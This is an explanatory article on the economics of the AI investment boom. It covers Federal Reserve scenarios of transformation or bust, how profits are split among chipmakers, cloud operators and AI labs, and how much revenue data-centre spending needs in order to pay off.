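# If AI transforms the economy or proves a bust: who gains, who loses and what happens to financial stability

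## What are the scenarios, and why do both worry economists?

The economic effects of artificial intelligence (AI) depend on how much the technology will add to economic output and how much of that value will reach the companies, shareholders and lenders who are paying to build it. Nobody yet knows either, but companies are already spending heavily. The Economist's *What if the AI investment boom faces a chill that shocks markets*, written in autumn 2025, put that year's AI infrastructure spending by America's large technology firms at nearly $400 billion. It also reported forecasts that global spending on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, would exceed $3 trillion by the end of 2028.

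Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve (the Fed, the US central bank), described three scenarios for AI when he opened a Fed conference on productivity and jobs on 16 November 2026 (*Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh*, 2026). *Kevin Warsh says Fed staff are modelling AI from boom to slowdown* (Stan, 2026) recounts them. In the first, AI raises productivity (output per hour of work), and workers share the gains with the owners of capital. Output grows faster than its long-run average, and the country stays close to full employment.

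Growth is also above average in the second scenario, but AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and unemployment climbs because people cannot move quickly into other jobs. "An SI-driven expansion could bring substantial labor market disruption," Warsh said (Inquisitr, *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", which is now the Fed's name for AI. President Donald Trump issued an executive order that requires federal agencies to use the term (Rugaber, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, 2026).

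In the third scenario, AI disappoints. After heavy investment and large stock market gains, investors come to expect lower returns, share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises. Part of the slowdown would come from less construction and fewer equipment orders. In his August speech, *In Our Time* (2026), Fed chair Warsh had attributed probably more than half of the year's growth in capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment) to the AI build-out, so a halt would remove much of what has been driving business investment. The economy would recover in time, Warsh said in November, "but without the productivity gains."

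The scenarios are illustrations in which Fed staff use simplified models to work out what would follow if AI took a given course, without estimating how likely that course is. In remarks that Pringle (2026) quotes in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, Fed Chair Kevin Warsh said that the most accurate scenario was probably one the staff had not drawn up. Warsh himself is fairly hopeful. According to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026), he said in October that AI would ultimately generate wealth, though the path might be "very bumpy".

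Two of the three paths are unpleasant. Workers may lose their jobs if AI succeeds, and investors and borrowers may lose money if it fails.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) gathers several statements of the first fear. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, believes that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and thinks new jobs probably won't fully make up the loss. Amodei sells AI to employers, so his claim also advertises his product. The economist Anton Korinek predicts that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly, AI that matches people at most mental work) is achieved, the economy may no longer need human labour. On the second fear, Common Dreams' *'A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario'* (2026) reported in December 2026 a warning from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that a crash in AI shares, weak adoption of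 AI in workplaces and rising energy prices could slow global growth in 2027 and 2028.

Still, workers as well as investors could suffer if AI fails. Warsh spoke of "a more notable rise in unemployment" in the third scenario, apparently compared with the second. That would make the failure of AI worse for jobs, at least for a while, than a boom that automates them. LPE Project's *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble Not the Apocalypse* goes further, arguing that the true risk to millions of American jobs is the financial bubble and that automation is a distraction. Part of the argument rests on companies that announced they had replaced staff with AI and later quietly rehired them. Such cases show that some employers overrated the tools they had at the time, but they are weak evidence about what better tools will do.

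### Is it a true dilemma?

In February 2026, Michael Barr, a member of the Fed's board, described a milder alternative to both a "jobless boom" and a stall. In this scenario, set out in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr 2026), AI spreads gradually, much as steam engines, electricity and personal computers did, though perhaps a bit faster. Productivity growth matches or beats that of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some occupations shrink while new ones appear, and unemployment might rise somewhat for a time, but adoption is slow enough for many people to retrain, and real wages rise. Barr judged that the research available by early 2026 fitted this path best, but did not rule out the other two.

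*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares the expectations of academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but growth only modestly above the usual forecasts and a small decline in the share of people working or looking for work. The economists gave "moderate" AI progress a 47% chance and "rapid" progress 14%, according to Forecasting Research's online summary of the same title. If progress is rapid, economists expect faster growth, greater inequality and millions of jobs disappearing, according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*.

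The 14% may be too low. The survey's definition of moderate progress already includes AI that can run semi-autonomous research laboratories, and Warsh said in August that AI had progressed faster than even its evangelists predicted a couple of years earlier. But the survey shows that many informed people expect something between the two extremes, and that many economists can imagine very capable AI in an economy that still looks familiar.

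Gradual adoption gives workers time to retrain, but it can still hurt investors by delaying the revenue that data-centre owners are counting on. The Economist observed that more than half of the spending had gone on servers and specialised chips that become obsolete within a few years. Owners who have to replace the chips before customers arrive will lose money even if the technology succeeds. Barr similarly worried that companies may install the machines faster than their customers can reorganise their work to use them.

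Both dangers could also arrive together: AI could displace a great many workers while competition wipes out its suppliers' profits, and neither group would gain from the other's losses. Households are also already paying a cost that falls outside all three of Warsh's scenarios, whichever path the economy takes. Rugaber reports that several of Warsh's colleagues at the Fed blame the AI build-out for raising the prices of chips, electronic components, electricity and copper, and therefore of phones and computers.

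### Whether AI works, and whether it pays

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating whether AI works with whether the people who paid for it earn a return. Here, AI "works" if the businesses and households that use it produce noticeably more, or better, than they would have without it. A model can solve very hard problems and still fail that test if few firms find a way to build it into their operations.

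In a transformation, AI raises productivity and output far above their earlier trend. In a bust, AI investment and valuations collapse because revenue falls short of what investors expected, whether or not the technology works. In a bubble, assets trade well above any plausible value of the income they will produce. Bubbles tend to end in busts, but a bust can also follow investments made at prices that were reasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

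Transformation and bust are therefore not opposites. They answer different questions, and the answers combine in four ways.

| | Funders earn a return | Funders lose money |
|---|---|---|
| **AI works** | Customers become more productive and pay enough for computing to cover the cost of the data centres. | AI goes the way of fibre-optic cable: the builders go bankrupt and everyone else keeps using the network. |
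| **AI disappoints** | A lender collects in full from a cloud company's advertising profits, although the data centre it financed stands half empty. | Warsh's third scenario: returns and share prices fall, and the productivity gains never come. |

The bottom left corner is real but small. When a technology adds little, one funder can gain only at the expense of someone else, in this case the cloud company's shareholders. Likewise, when an early investor sells near the peak, the later buyer takes the loss.

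Sceptics place AI in the bottom row. Storm, in *Russell's Teapot*, cites a survey of 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Australia and Germany that were using generative AI (the kind that produces text, images or code). About 80% reported no measurable effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Warsh conceded in November that American productivity growth had not yet risen sharply. This evidence does not settle which row AI belongs in. Barr points to research on manufacturers whose productivity fell after they adopted a new technology and rose only after they had adjusted to it. Firms at the start of that process would give the same answers as those in Storm's survey. The three years also include a period when AI models were much weaker.

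The top right corner deserves the most attention because it is the easiest to overlook. A technology can work and still lose investors money. People who are confident that AI works tend to miss this and conclude that investing in it is safe, while those who expect a crash tend to conclude that the technology is a fraud. In the early 2000s telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could fill with paying traffic. Worldcom and Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy and a wave of bond defaults followed, as Barr recalls. The cable itself worked, and those networks still carry data.

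An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone making a technical mistake. Suppose an operator spends $1 billion on chips and plans to rent them out for $450 million a year over a working life of three years. The chips perform as promised and customers use them around the clock. But rivals have been building too, and competition pushes the rent down to $300 million a year. Over three years the operator takes in $900 million, which is less than the chips cost, and it also has to pay for electricity. Customers get the computing they wanted for $450 million less than the operator planned to charge. If they would have paid the planned price, all of that saving is consumer surplus, the benefit users receive beyond the price they pay, so value the investor expected to collect has gone to customers instead.

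Investors can also back the wrong version of a technology that succeeds. The Economist gives the example of electricity in 19th-century America, where alternating current won and the firms that had bet on direct current had to consolidate. Something similar would happen today if customers switched to smaller language models that need less computing power than the new data centres were meant to supply. Even if AGI arrives, in the magazine's view, some shareholders would earn enormous returns and many others would lose heavily.

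### Who pays whom

Which investors win and which lose depends on where they stand in a chain of companies that pay one another for AI. The chain starts with a user, perhaps a law firm that subscribes to a tool for reviewing contracts. The application firm behind the tool pays a model lab, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic that trains AI models and sells access to them. Labs usually charge by the token, a fragment of text that may be a short word or part of a longer one. To run its models, the lab rents computing from a data-centre operator. The biggest operators, known as hyperscalers, are a few cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Other operators include the neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI computing and depend heavily on borrowing.

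The operator buys electricity from power companies and chips from a designer, most often Nvidia. Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it pays manufacturers, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make its processors. It also pays companies such as South Korea's SK Hynix for the fast memory that feeds data to those processors. Users' money therefore passes back along this chain towards the factories, in return for computing.

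Real companies don't fit this picture neatly. Alphabet, for example, designs chips, runs data centres, trains models and sells applications. Shareholders and lenders also put in large sums alongside the money from users, above all at the labs and the data centres. A record profit at a chip designer therefore shows that operators are buying chips, but not whether they are paying with money from users or from investors. Only money from users can support the chain indefinitely.

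In an August speech, Warsh asked how much of the surplus in this chain would go early on to the owners of scarce assets, including AI labs, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers, and how much businesses and consumers would receive over time. Economists call the scarce-asset owners' share economic rent, which is profit above what would keep an asset or a firm in its present use. If a memory maker would keep running a factory for a profit of $1 billion a year, and a shortage lets it earn $3 billion, then $2 billion of that is rent. The shortage also gives rivals a reason to build factories. Once they have, the $2 billion goes to whichever link in the chain is then hardest to replace, or to the users if no link is.

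## Who earns the money from AI now?

The largest profits from AI currently go to chip suppliers, above all Nvidia. For the quarter ending 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and an operating profit (profit before interest and tax) of $77.5 billion. In roughly the same three months, OpenAI's operating loss was bigger than its revenue.

### Following one dollar

Suppose a law firm pays $1 for a contract-review tool, and the application firm that sells it spends 40 cents of that on access to a model. The 40 cents is an invented figure, and application firms vary widely in how much they spend on models. Most of the dollar's path from there can be traced using real company accounts.

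If the lab is Anthropic, about 23 of the 40 cents go on computing. Anthropic has had to publish its accounts because it has filed for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Computing and infrastructure cost it about $9.9 billion between July and September 2026, or 58% of revenue, according to the Chinese business site 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). The other 17 cents have to cover salaries, marketing and any profit.

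The 23 cents go to a cloud operator, which has to pay for electricity, buildings and machines. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of the cost of a data centre. Suppose the operator spends 12 cents on Nvidia's systems and has 11 left for everything else, including its own profit. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after paying for the goods it sells, was 74.8%, so about 3 of its 12 cents go to TSMC, the memory makers and other suppliers. Nvidia spends roughly 1 cent on research and other expenses, leaving 8 cents of operating profit.

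Nvidia therefore makes more profit from the 12 cents that reach it than Anthropic makes from its 40. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which comes to 6 cents of the 40. The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and some charitable donations. With those costs included, Anthropic lost about 1 cent.

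In practice, the operator buys chips before the customers arrive, whereas the example spreads the cost over customers' payments, a few cents at a time. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter, about four times the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison is rough, since companies such as Meta also use Nvidia's chips for their own products. But much of Nvidia's revenue clearly comes from its customers' older businesses, or from their lenders and shareholders, and not yet from people paying for AI.

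### What the accounts show

| Company | What it sells | Period | Revenue | Operating profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips and systems | Quarter to 25 Oct 2026 | $115.8bn | $77.5bn | 67% |
| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | Jul–Sep 2025 | $33.1bn | $16.7bn | 51% |
| SK Hynix | Memory | Jul–Sep 2025 | 24.4tn won | 11.4tn won | 47% |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud computing | Jul–Sep 2025 | $33.0bn | $11.4bn | 35% |
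| Google Cloud | Cloud computing | Jul–Sep 2025 | $15.2bn | $3.6bn | 24% |
| CoreWeave | AI computing | Jul–Sep 2026 | $3.66bn | −$0.71bn (net, after interest) | −19% |
| Anthropic | Models | Jul–Sep 2026 | $17.0bn | −$0.57bn (adjusted: +$2.46bn) | −3% (adjusted: +15%) |
| OpenAI | Models | Jul–Sep 2026 | $10.0bn | −$10.9bn (adjusted) | −109% |

The rows for TSMC, SK Hynix and the two cloud units use the companies' third-quarter 2025 results, so they are a year older than the rest. Nvidia's revenue has doubled since then, and the figures for these businesses have probably changed a lot too. The cloud units also sell ordinary storage and databases, so not all of their profit comes from AI. Whole-company figures are even less useful here. 财经网 lists third-quarter 2026 revenue of $127.6 billion for Google and $92.3 billion for Microsoft, but those totals include search advertising and office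 software.

OpenAI's figures come from documents for its investors. Its revenue rose by nearly half in a single quarter, to $10 billion, but its loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Per dollar of revenue, the loss shrank from about $1.50 to $1.09. These losses exclude pay in shares. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the finance site 金融界, relays Wall Street Journal reporting that this pay came to $2.6 billion, which would bring the $10.9 billion loss to $13.5 billion.

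Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing at short notice, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts, and had taken a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations. The donations may not recur on that scale, but the spending on computing is more worrying because Anthropic needed it to serve its customers.

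A company's cash flow can differ from its profit or loss. According to Tully, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, and it spent only $482 million on equipment. That left about $3.45 billion of free cash flow, the cash remaining after investment. This was possible because Anthropic mostly rented its computing, though it is now starting to buy its own chips.

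CoreWeave, which owns the machines, plans to spend far more than it takes in, with capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 on revenue of about $13 billion, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Its chief executive said adjusted operating margins had reached double digits, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave hits double-digit margins a quarter ahead of schedule* (2026). But net interest of $846 million, or 23 cents of every dollar of revenue, turned that profit into a loss. CoreWeave's lenders are in effect another layer of the chain, and they currently earn more from its data centres than its shareholders do.

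The hyperscalers can pay for much more with their own cash. Amazon's operations produced $130.7 billion of cash in the year to September 2025, and $14.8 billion was left after it bought property and equipment, including warehouses. Nvidia, by contrast, has trouble finding uses for its money. In its latest quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share purchases, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together took in from customers.

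News reports about the labs often quote annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's sales multiplied up to a full year. For a fast-growing company, this is far above what it has sold. Anthropic's third quarter, multiplied by four, gives $68 billion, while its actual revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33 billion. The annualised figure fairly describes the company's current pace, but treating it as a year's income makes it a forecast. It also depends on the company's method. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. Its actual revenue for the third quarter was $10 billion.

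### Why some layers keep more than others

Scarcity explains much of the pattern. Few companies can design a leading AI chip, and only a handful can make one or supply its memory. Buyers currently want more than these companies can supply, so much of the suppliers' profit is economic rent. Owners of working data centres have lately collected some rent too, as Anthropic's bill for short-notice computing shows. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72% next quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). This is weak evidence that the shortage is ending, because the forecast covers only one quarter and was made while Nvidia is introducing a new generation of systems.

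Switching costs also protect Nvidia. Programmers have spent years writing software for its chips, and moving it to another maker's chips takes time and risks new errors. The labs have less protection, because a business that reaches a model through a few lines of code can often switch to a rival the following week. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to keep paying for the capacity it has reserved.

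So far customers have mostly stayed. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. That is strong loyalty for a product that is so easy to switch away from, but many customers were only beginning to use AI seriously during that period, and their spending cannot keep growing at anything like that rate.

The biggest buyers can also design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do. A custom chip saves its owner Nvidia's margin on every unit and gives the owner bargaining power when it buys from Nvidia. Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers were $60.1 billion in the latest quarter. Its other data-centre customers, including neoclouds and industrial firms, bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year before. Those figures imply that sales to hyperscalers grew by about 70%. Custom chips may explain part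 of the difference in growth, but the smaller buyers also started from a much lower base.

Competition among the labs, however, pushes prices down. Several companies sell models of similar quality, and others release models that anyone can download and run. Nolan reports that discounts and price cuts on new models reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Its revenue still rose by $5.4 billion because customers used its models so much more.

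Finally, serving each user costs AI labs more than it cost older software companies. Once a firm has written a spreadsheet program, another user costs it almost nothing, but every question to an AI model uses chips and electricity. If a subscriber pays $20 a month and the average question costs the lab 2 cents to answer, the lab makes $10 on a customer who asks 500 questions and loses $10 on one who asks 1,500. A free user costs the lab money from the first question. These costs probably help explain the gap between the two labs, since Anthropic sells mainly to businesses and OpenAI built its service around consumers, many of whom pay nothing. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February, and by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year. OpenAI's president has since said that businesses now provide most of its revenue.

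The cost of computing can change a lab's margin quickly. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing, according to Tully. It earned $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and about $1.71 in the third, after expensive short-notice purchases.

### Why profits look high during a building boom

While construction is growing, the combined profits of all these companies look too high, even if every one of them follows the accounting rules. This is because chip sellers record the revenue from a sale faster than chip buyers record the expense.

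If an operator buys $30 billion of Nvidia's systems, about $20 billion of that is operating profit for Nvidia at its current margin, and Nvidia records all of it in the quarter of the sale. The operator records no expense at the time of purchase, because it has exchanged cash for equipment of the same value. It spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the machines, as a charge called depreciation. Over five years, that comes to $1.5 billion a quarter.

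If no customer ever pays to use the machines, Nvidia still reports a profit of $20 billion in the first quarter and the operator a loss of $1.5 billion, so together they appear to have made $18.5 billion. Over the next 19 quarters, the operator records another $28.5 billion of depreciation, which turns the combined profit into a $10 billion loss. That is the amount Nvidia spent on making and selling the systems, so the loss existed from the start but took five years to appear in the accounts.

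If one company had both made and used the chips, it could not have reported the $20 billion, because a company can't book a profit on a sale to itself. Google already does this on a smaller scale, and books no profit when it supplies its own chips to its own data centres.

In a real boom, customers pay something and operators buy new machines every quarter. While purchases keep growing, the buyers' depreciation lags behind the profits that suppliers record immediately. Construction adds to this lag, because depreciation starts only when a data centre is ready for use. Once purchases stop growing, depreciation catches up. After five years of steady purchases at $30 billion a quarter, the operator in the example would record $30 billion of depreciation every quarter, while Nvidia would still record $20 billion of profit. Before electricity and other running costs, the two companies together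 would then need at least $10 billion a quarter from customers to break even, and the operator alone would need $30 billion.

Nvidia's profit is still real, because it has received the money or soon will. Its shareholders can keep what it pays them even if the machines later go unused. But the combined profit of Nvidia and its customers is misleading, particularly for someone who owns shares in both and treats this year's total as a normal year's earnings.

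### Gains on stakes in the labs

Some of the income that Alphabet and Amazon report comes from owning part of Anthropic. A stake in a private company has no daily market price, so the owner usually revalues it when new investors buy in at a different price. Suppose a cloud company pays $4 billion for a stake in an AI lab, which later sells new shares to other investors at three times the price. The cloud company now values its stake at $12 billion and records an $8 billion gain, although it has received no cash.

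These gains can substantially change a company's quarterly profit. Amazon reported net income of $21.2 billion for the third quarter of 2025, and its pre-tax profit included $9.5 billion of gains on Anthropic, nearly as much as the $11.4 billion operating profit from its entire cloud business, Amazon Web Services. Alphabet reported $12.8 billion of income from outside its operations in the same quarter, mainly from revaluing stakes in private companies, though it didn't break the sum down by company.

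Both companies record such gains below operating profit, separately from sales, so a careful reader can exclude them. Both also earn revenue by renting computing to Anthropic, although some of that money may have come from their own investments in the lab, an example of circular financing. If Anthropic later sold shares at a lower price, both companies would have to record losses on their stakes, quite possibly in the same quarters in which their cloud units were losing business.

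Anthropic records the same rise in value as a loss. It had borrowed through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As the shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and Anthropic has to record the increase as a cost. This cost accounts for $21.9 billion of its $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. Investors' growing enthusiasm for Anthropic greatly increased both Amazon's profit and Anthropic's loss, so net income alone gives a misleading picture of how either company is doing.

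### What present profits can predict

Nvidia's profits are a poor guide to whether AI will transform the economy or prove a bust, because they reflect what chip buyers expect to earn later and would look much the same a year before either outcome. Nvidia expects more orders. It forecasts revenue of about $130 billion for the next quarter, and its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to secwatch.observer. Its managers know their customers' plans well, so the forecast is good evidence about the next few quarters. But if those customers then cut back, Nvidia would have to pay for parts it could not sell.

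OpenAI's losses are equally hard to interpret. The company may be losing money because customers will not pay enough for its product, or because it is spending early to win a market it expects to be profitable later. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell, which fits the second explanation somewhat better, but one quarter's improvement is not enough evidence to decide between them.

Anthropic's accounts are more informative, since they record what customers paid. More than 11,900 customers each paid it at least $100,000 over the past year, up from 950 a year earlier, and its revenue comfortably exceeds its spending on computing. This is strong evidence against a bust in which hardly anyone will pay for AI. It is weaker evidence that AI raises output, because firms sometimes spend heavily on tools that don't help them. Only data on the customers' own productivity can show whether AI is helping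 them.

It is unclear from Anthropic's accounts whether the people funding AI will earn a return. The company's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, which is still very fast, and its adjusted margin fell from 19% to 15%. It has also promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly the next two decades, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Nearly all of that spending is on computing.

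## How much must AI earn to repay the investment?

Anthropic has promised to pay for about two decades of computing, but its suppliers have to build most of the data centres before that money arrives. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts total capital expenditure at the five largest American data-centre builders at $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. In June, Wachter and Wachter estimated that it would reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027.

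| Capital expenditure ($bn) | 2022 | 2025 | 2026, June forecast | 2026, October forecast | 2027, estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 132 | 200 | 220 | 285 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 65 | 175 | 170 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 21 | 65 | – | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 381 | 755 | 720–740 without Oracle | 1,090 |

The 2026 forecasts come mostly from the companies themselves. No company has published a figure for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated those figures from signed contracts, leases and recent growth. Microsoft's and Oracle's financial years end in the spring and summer, so the historical totals combine slightly different periods.

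The October column comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which tracks the four companies other than Oracle. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their full-year forecasts are now $30 billion to $50 billion higher than in June, even though Microsoft cut its own by $5 billion because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Their combined twelve-month free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, and third-quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta.

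Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud unit accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the third quarter. Total spending at the five companies was flat at around $150 billion in 2022 and 2023, before the AI build-out accelerated. Subtracting the 2022 level from the 2026 forecast gives a rough estimate of $600 billion for AI. The estimate is imprecise because the companies were already buying some AI equipment in 2022, and their ordinary spending has probably grown since. The table also leaves out smaller builders. Wachter and Wachter expect Elon Musk's xAI and the neoclouds to add about $95 billion in 2026.

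### From investment to required revenue

The owner of a data centre has to recover what it paid, plus a return on the money while it is tied up. The yearly amount follows from the same formula that banks use to set mortgage payments:

annual capital charge = investment × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the required annual return and n is the number of years the asset lasts. A $100 machine that lasts five years and must earn 10% a year has to bring in $26.38 a year. Over five years that comes to about $132, of which $100 repays the purchase and $32 is the return.

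Customers have to pay more than the capital charge because the owner also has to cover electricity, staff and repairs. The revenue required is the capital charge divided by the share of revenue left after those running costs.

Suppose the five companies invest $755 billion in a year, with 60% spent on chips that last five years and 40% on buildings that last twenty. They want a 10% return, and 60% of revenue is left after running costs. To recover their investment and earn that return, they need about $119.5 billion a year for the $453 billion of chips and $35.5 billion a year for the $302 billion of buildings. That totals $155 billion a year after running costs, which requires about $258 billion of annual revenue.

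| Change to the example | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|
| None | $258bn |
| Chips last six years | $233bn |
| Chips last three years | $363bn |
| Required return is 15% | $306bn |
| Chips take 80% of the money | $295bn |
| Only 40% of revenue is left after running costs | $387bn |

The split between chips and buildings is realistic. Alphabet said servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of its technical investment in the third quarter. Goldman Sachs's assumptions for Nvidia's Rubin chips imply about 60%. Tully's 80% is at the high end.

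A 10% return is fairly modest for such a risky investment. Wachter and Wachter assume a 15% return and that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year. Every $100 of capital then has to earn $40 after running costs in its first year, compared with about $21 in the example. The difference is partly because they apply the rapid loss of value to buildings as well as chips.

The share of revenue left after running costs is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on rents. If an operator collects $100 in rent and spends $40 on running costs, it keeps 60%. If competition halves the rent and running costs stay the same, it keeps $10 out of $50, or 20%.

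The formula also assumes that a chip earns the same every year, whereas older chips usually rent for less. If the chips' earnings after running costs fall by 20% a year, they have to bring in about $171 billion in their first year instead of $119.5 billion. An operator whose new data centre only just covers its charge in the first year is therefore probably losing money.

Each of these figures covers one year's investment. The next year's data centres need their own customers, while the earlier ones still have to be paid for. The following table assumes that equipment starts earning revenue the year after it is bought, and excludes everything bought before 2025.

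| Year | Investment in use | Revenue needed, five-year chips | Revenue needed, three-year chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $381bn | $130bn | $183bn |
| 2027 | $1,136bn | $389bn | $546bn |
| 2028 | $2,226bn | $762bn | $1,069bn |

Leaving out $155 billion a year of ordinary spending lowers the 2028 requirement to about $600 billion if chips last five years. Data-centre owners have to receive that much, so users have to spend more than that on AI. Anthropic spends 58% of its revenue on computing. If all the money came through labs that spend the same share, they would need more than $1 trillion in revenue.

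### How long do chips stay useful?

If chips last three years instead of five, the revenue needed each year to repay a single year's investment rises by over $100 billion. Much of the public argument, though, is about depreciation, because spreading a chip's cost over more years raises the profit a company reports early on.

Before 2022 large technology companies mostly assumed that servers would last three to four years. Microsoft and Alphabet then moved from four years to six, and Meta moved in stages to five and a half. Alphabet's change cut its 2023 depreciation by $3.9 billion. Amazon had gone from three years to six by 2024, but in February 2025 it shortened the period to five years for some equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the longer schedules reduced annual depreciation across the four companies by more than $10 billion.

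Michael Burry, the investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, called the practice a common kind of fraud. He estimated that big technology companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, as Fortune (2025) reported. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated.

If Burry is right about how long chips last, companies are probably understating their costs by more than he estimated, because he made the estimate before the 2026 spending increases. The $453 billion of chips in the example costs $75.5 billion a year if spread over six years, or $151 billion a year if spread over three. Companies could therefore overstate their profits by about $75 billion a year for three years on 2026 purchases alone, and then spend the next three years recording costs for chips they no longer used.

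However, a new depreciation schedule would not change how much cash a company has spent or how much its chips earn. Whether the investment is repaid depends on how long customers will pay to use the chips, and the evidence on that is thin. Burry and the Princeton researcher Mihir Kshirsagar both put the realistic life at two or three years, according to Shine's *AI’s US$400b problem*. Nvidia defends four to six years, citing how customers use its chips, but it has an interest in a longer estimate because buyers will pay more for a chip they expect to last.

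Breakdowns alone don't justify the shorter estimate. Shine cites a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. At that rate, 62% of chips would still work after five years, even without repairs.

Obsolescence is the more serious threat, because new chips do more work with the same electricity. Suppose an old chip rents for $1 an hour and costs 30 cents to run, so its owner makes 70 cents. If the site has spare electricity, the owner should keep the chip on, however good newer models are. If it doesn't, the old chip is using power that a new one could use. Suppose the new chip would make $4 an hour after running costs, with a capital charge of $2.50. The owner should then scrap the old chip, even though it still works, because the new one would leave $1.50 an hour instead of 70 cents.

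Chips that now train the most advanced models may also move to less demanding uses later, as theCUBE Research expects. Its analysts still think that faster product cycles will shorten depreciation schedules from six years to about five.

Computing is scarce at the moment, as Anthropic's expensive short-notice purchases show, so even older chips can find customers. This supports the longer estimates of chip life for now, but it doesn't show how long chips would last in a glut. If companies build more capacity than customers want, rents will fall and owners will switch off old chips sooner. An owner that had planned on needing $258 billion might then need $363 billion, just as its customers were paying less.

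### What the published estimates assume

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that the United States will invest $10.3 trillion in AI data centres between 2025 and 2032. That averages 3.63% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything the country produces) per year. A gigawatt of capacity, enough to supply perhaps 750,000 to a million American homes, costs about $41 billion. At that price, the 183 gigawatts due to open by 2032 would cost $7.5 trillion. The rest is early spending on another 118 gigawatts that would open later.

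In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh had estimated $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year. Even that exceeded the 2.4% that America spent on railways between 1865 and 1890, and was more than three times the 0.8% it spent on telecommunications between 1996 and 2003. The March estimate drew on announced and planned projects, some of which developers may never build.

The projection covers costs, not revenue. Spread evenly, the spending comes to about $1.3 trillion a year, two-thirds of it for computing equipment. Under the same assumptions about return, lifetimes and running costs as in the earlier example, each year's spending would have to generate about $460 billion of revenue annually.

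Other forecasts of annual AI infrastructure spending in 2030 range from $1.21 trillion, by the research firm IDC, to $3.8 trillion, by the bank Citi, according to Software Strategies Blog. Most of the gap comes from what each forecaster includes.

The consultancy Gartner (2026) calculated that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover investment and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to receive at most $3.6 trillion, which leaves a gap of at least $4.9 trillion. Cooter (2026), in *AI datacenter capex will far exceed forecast revenue through 2030*, notes that the consultancy Bain had recently reached similar findings.

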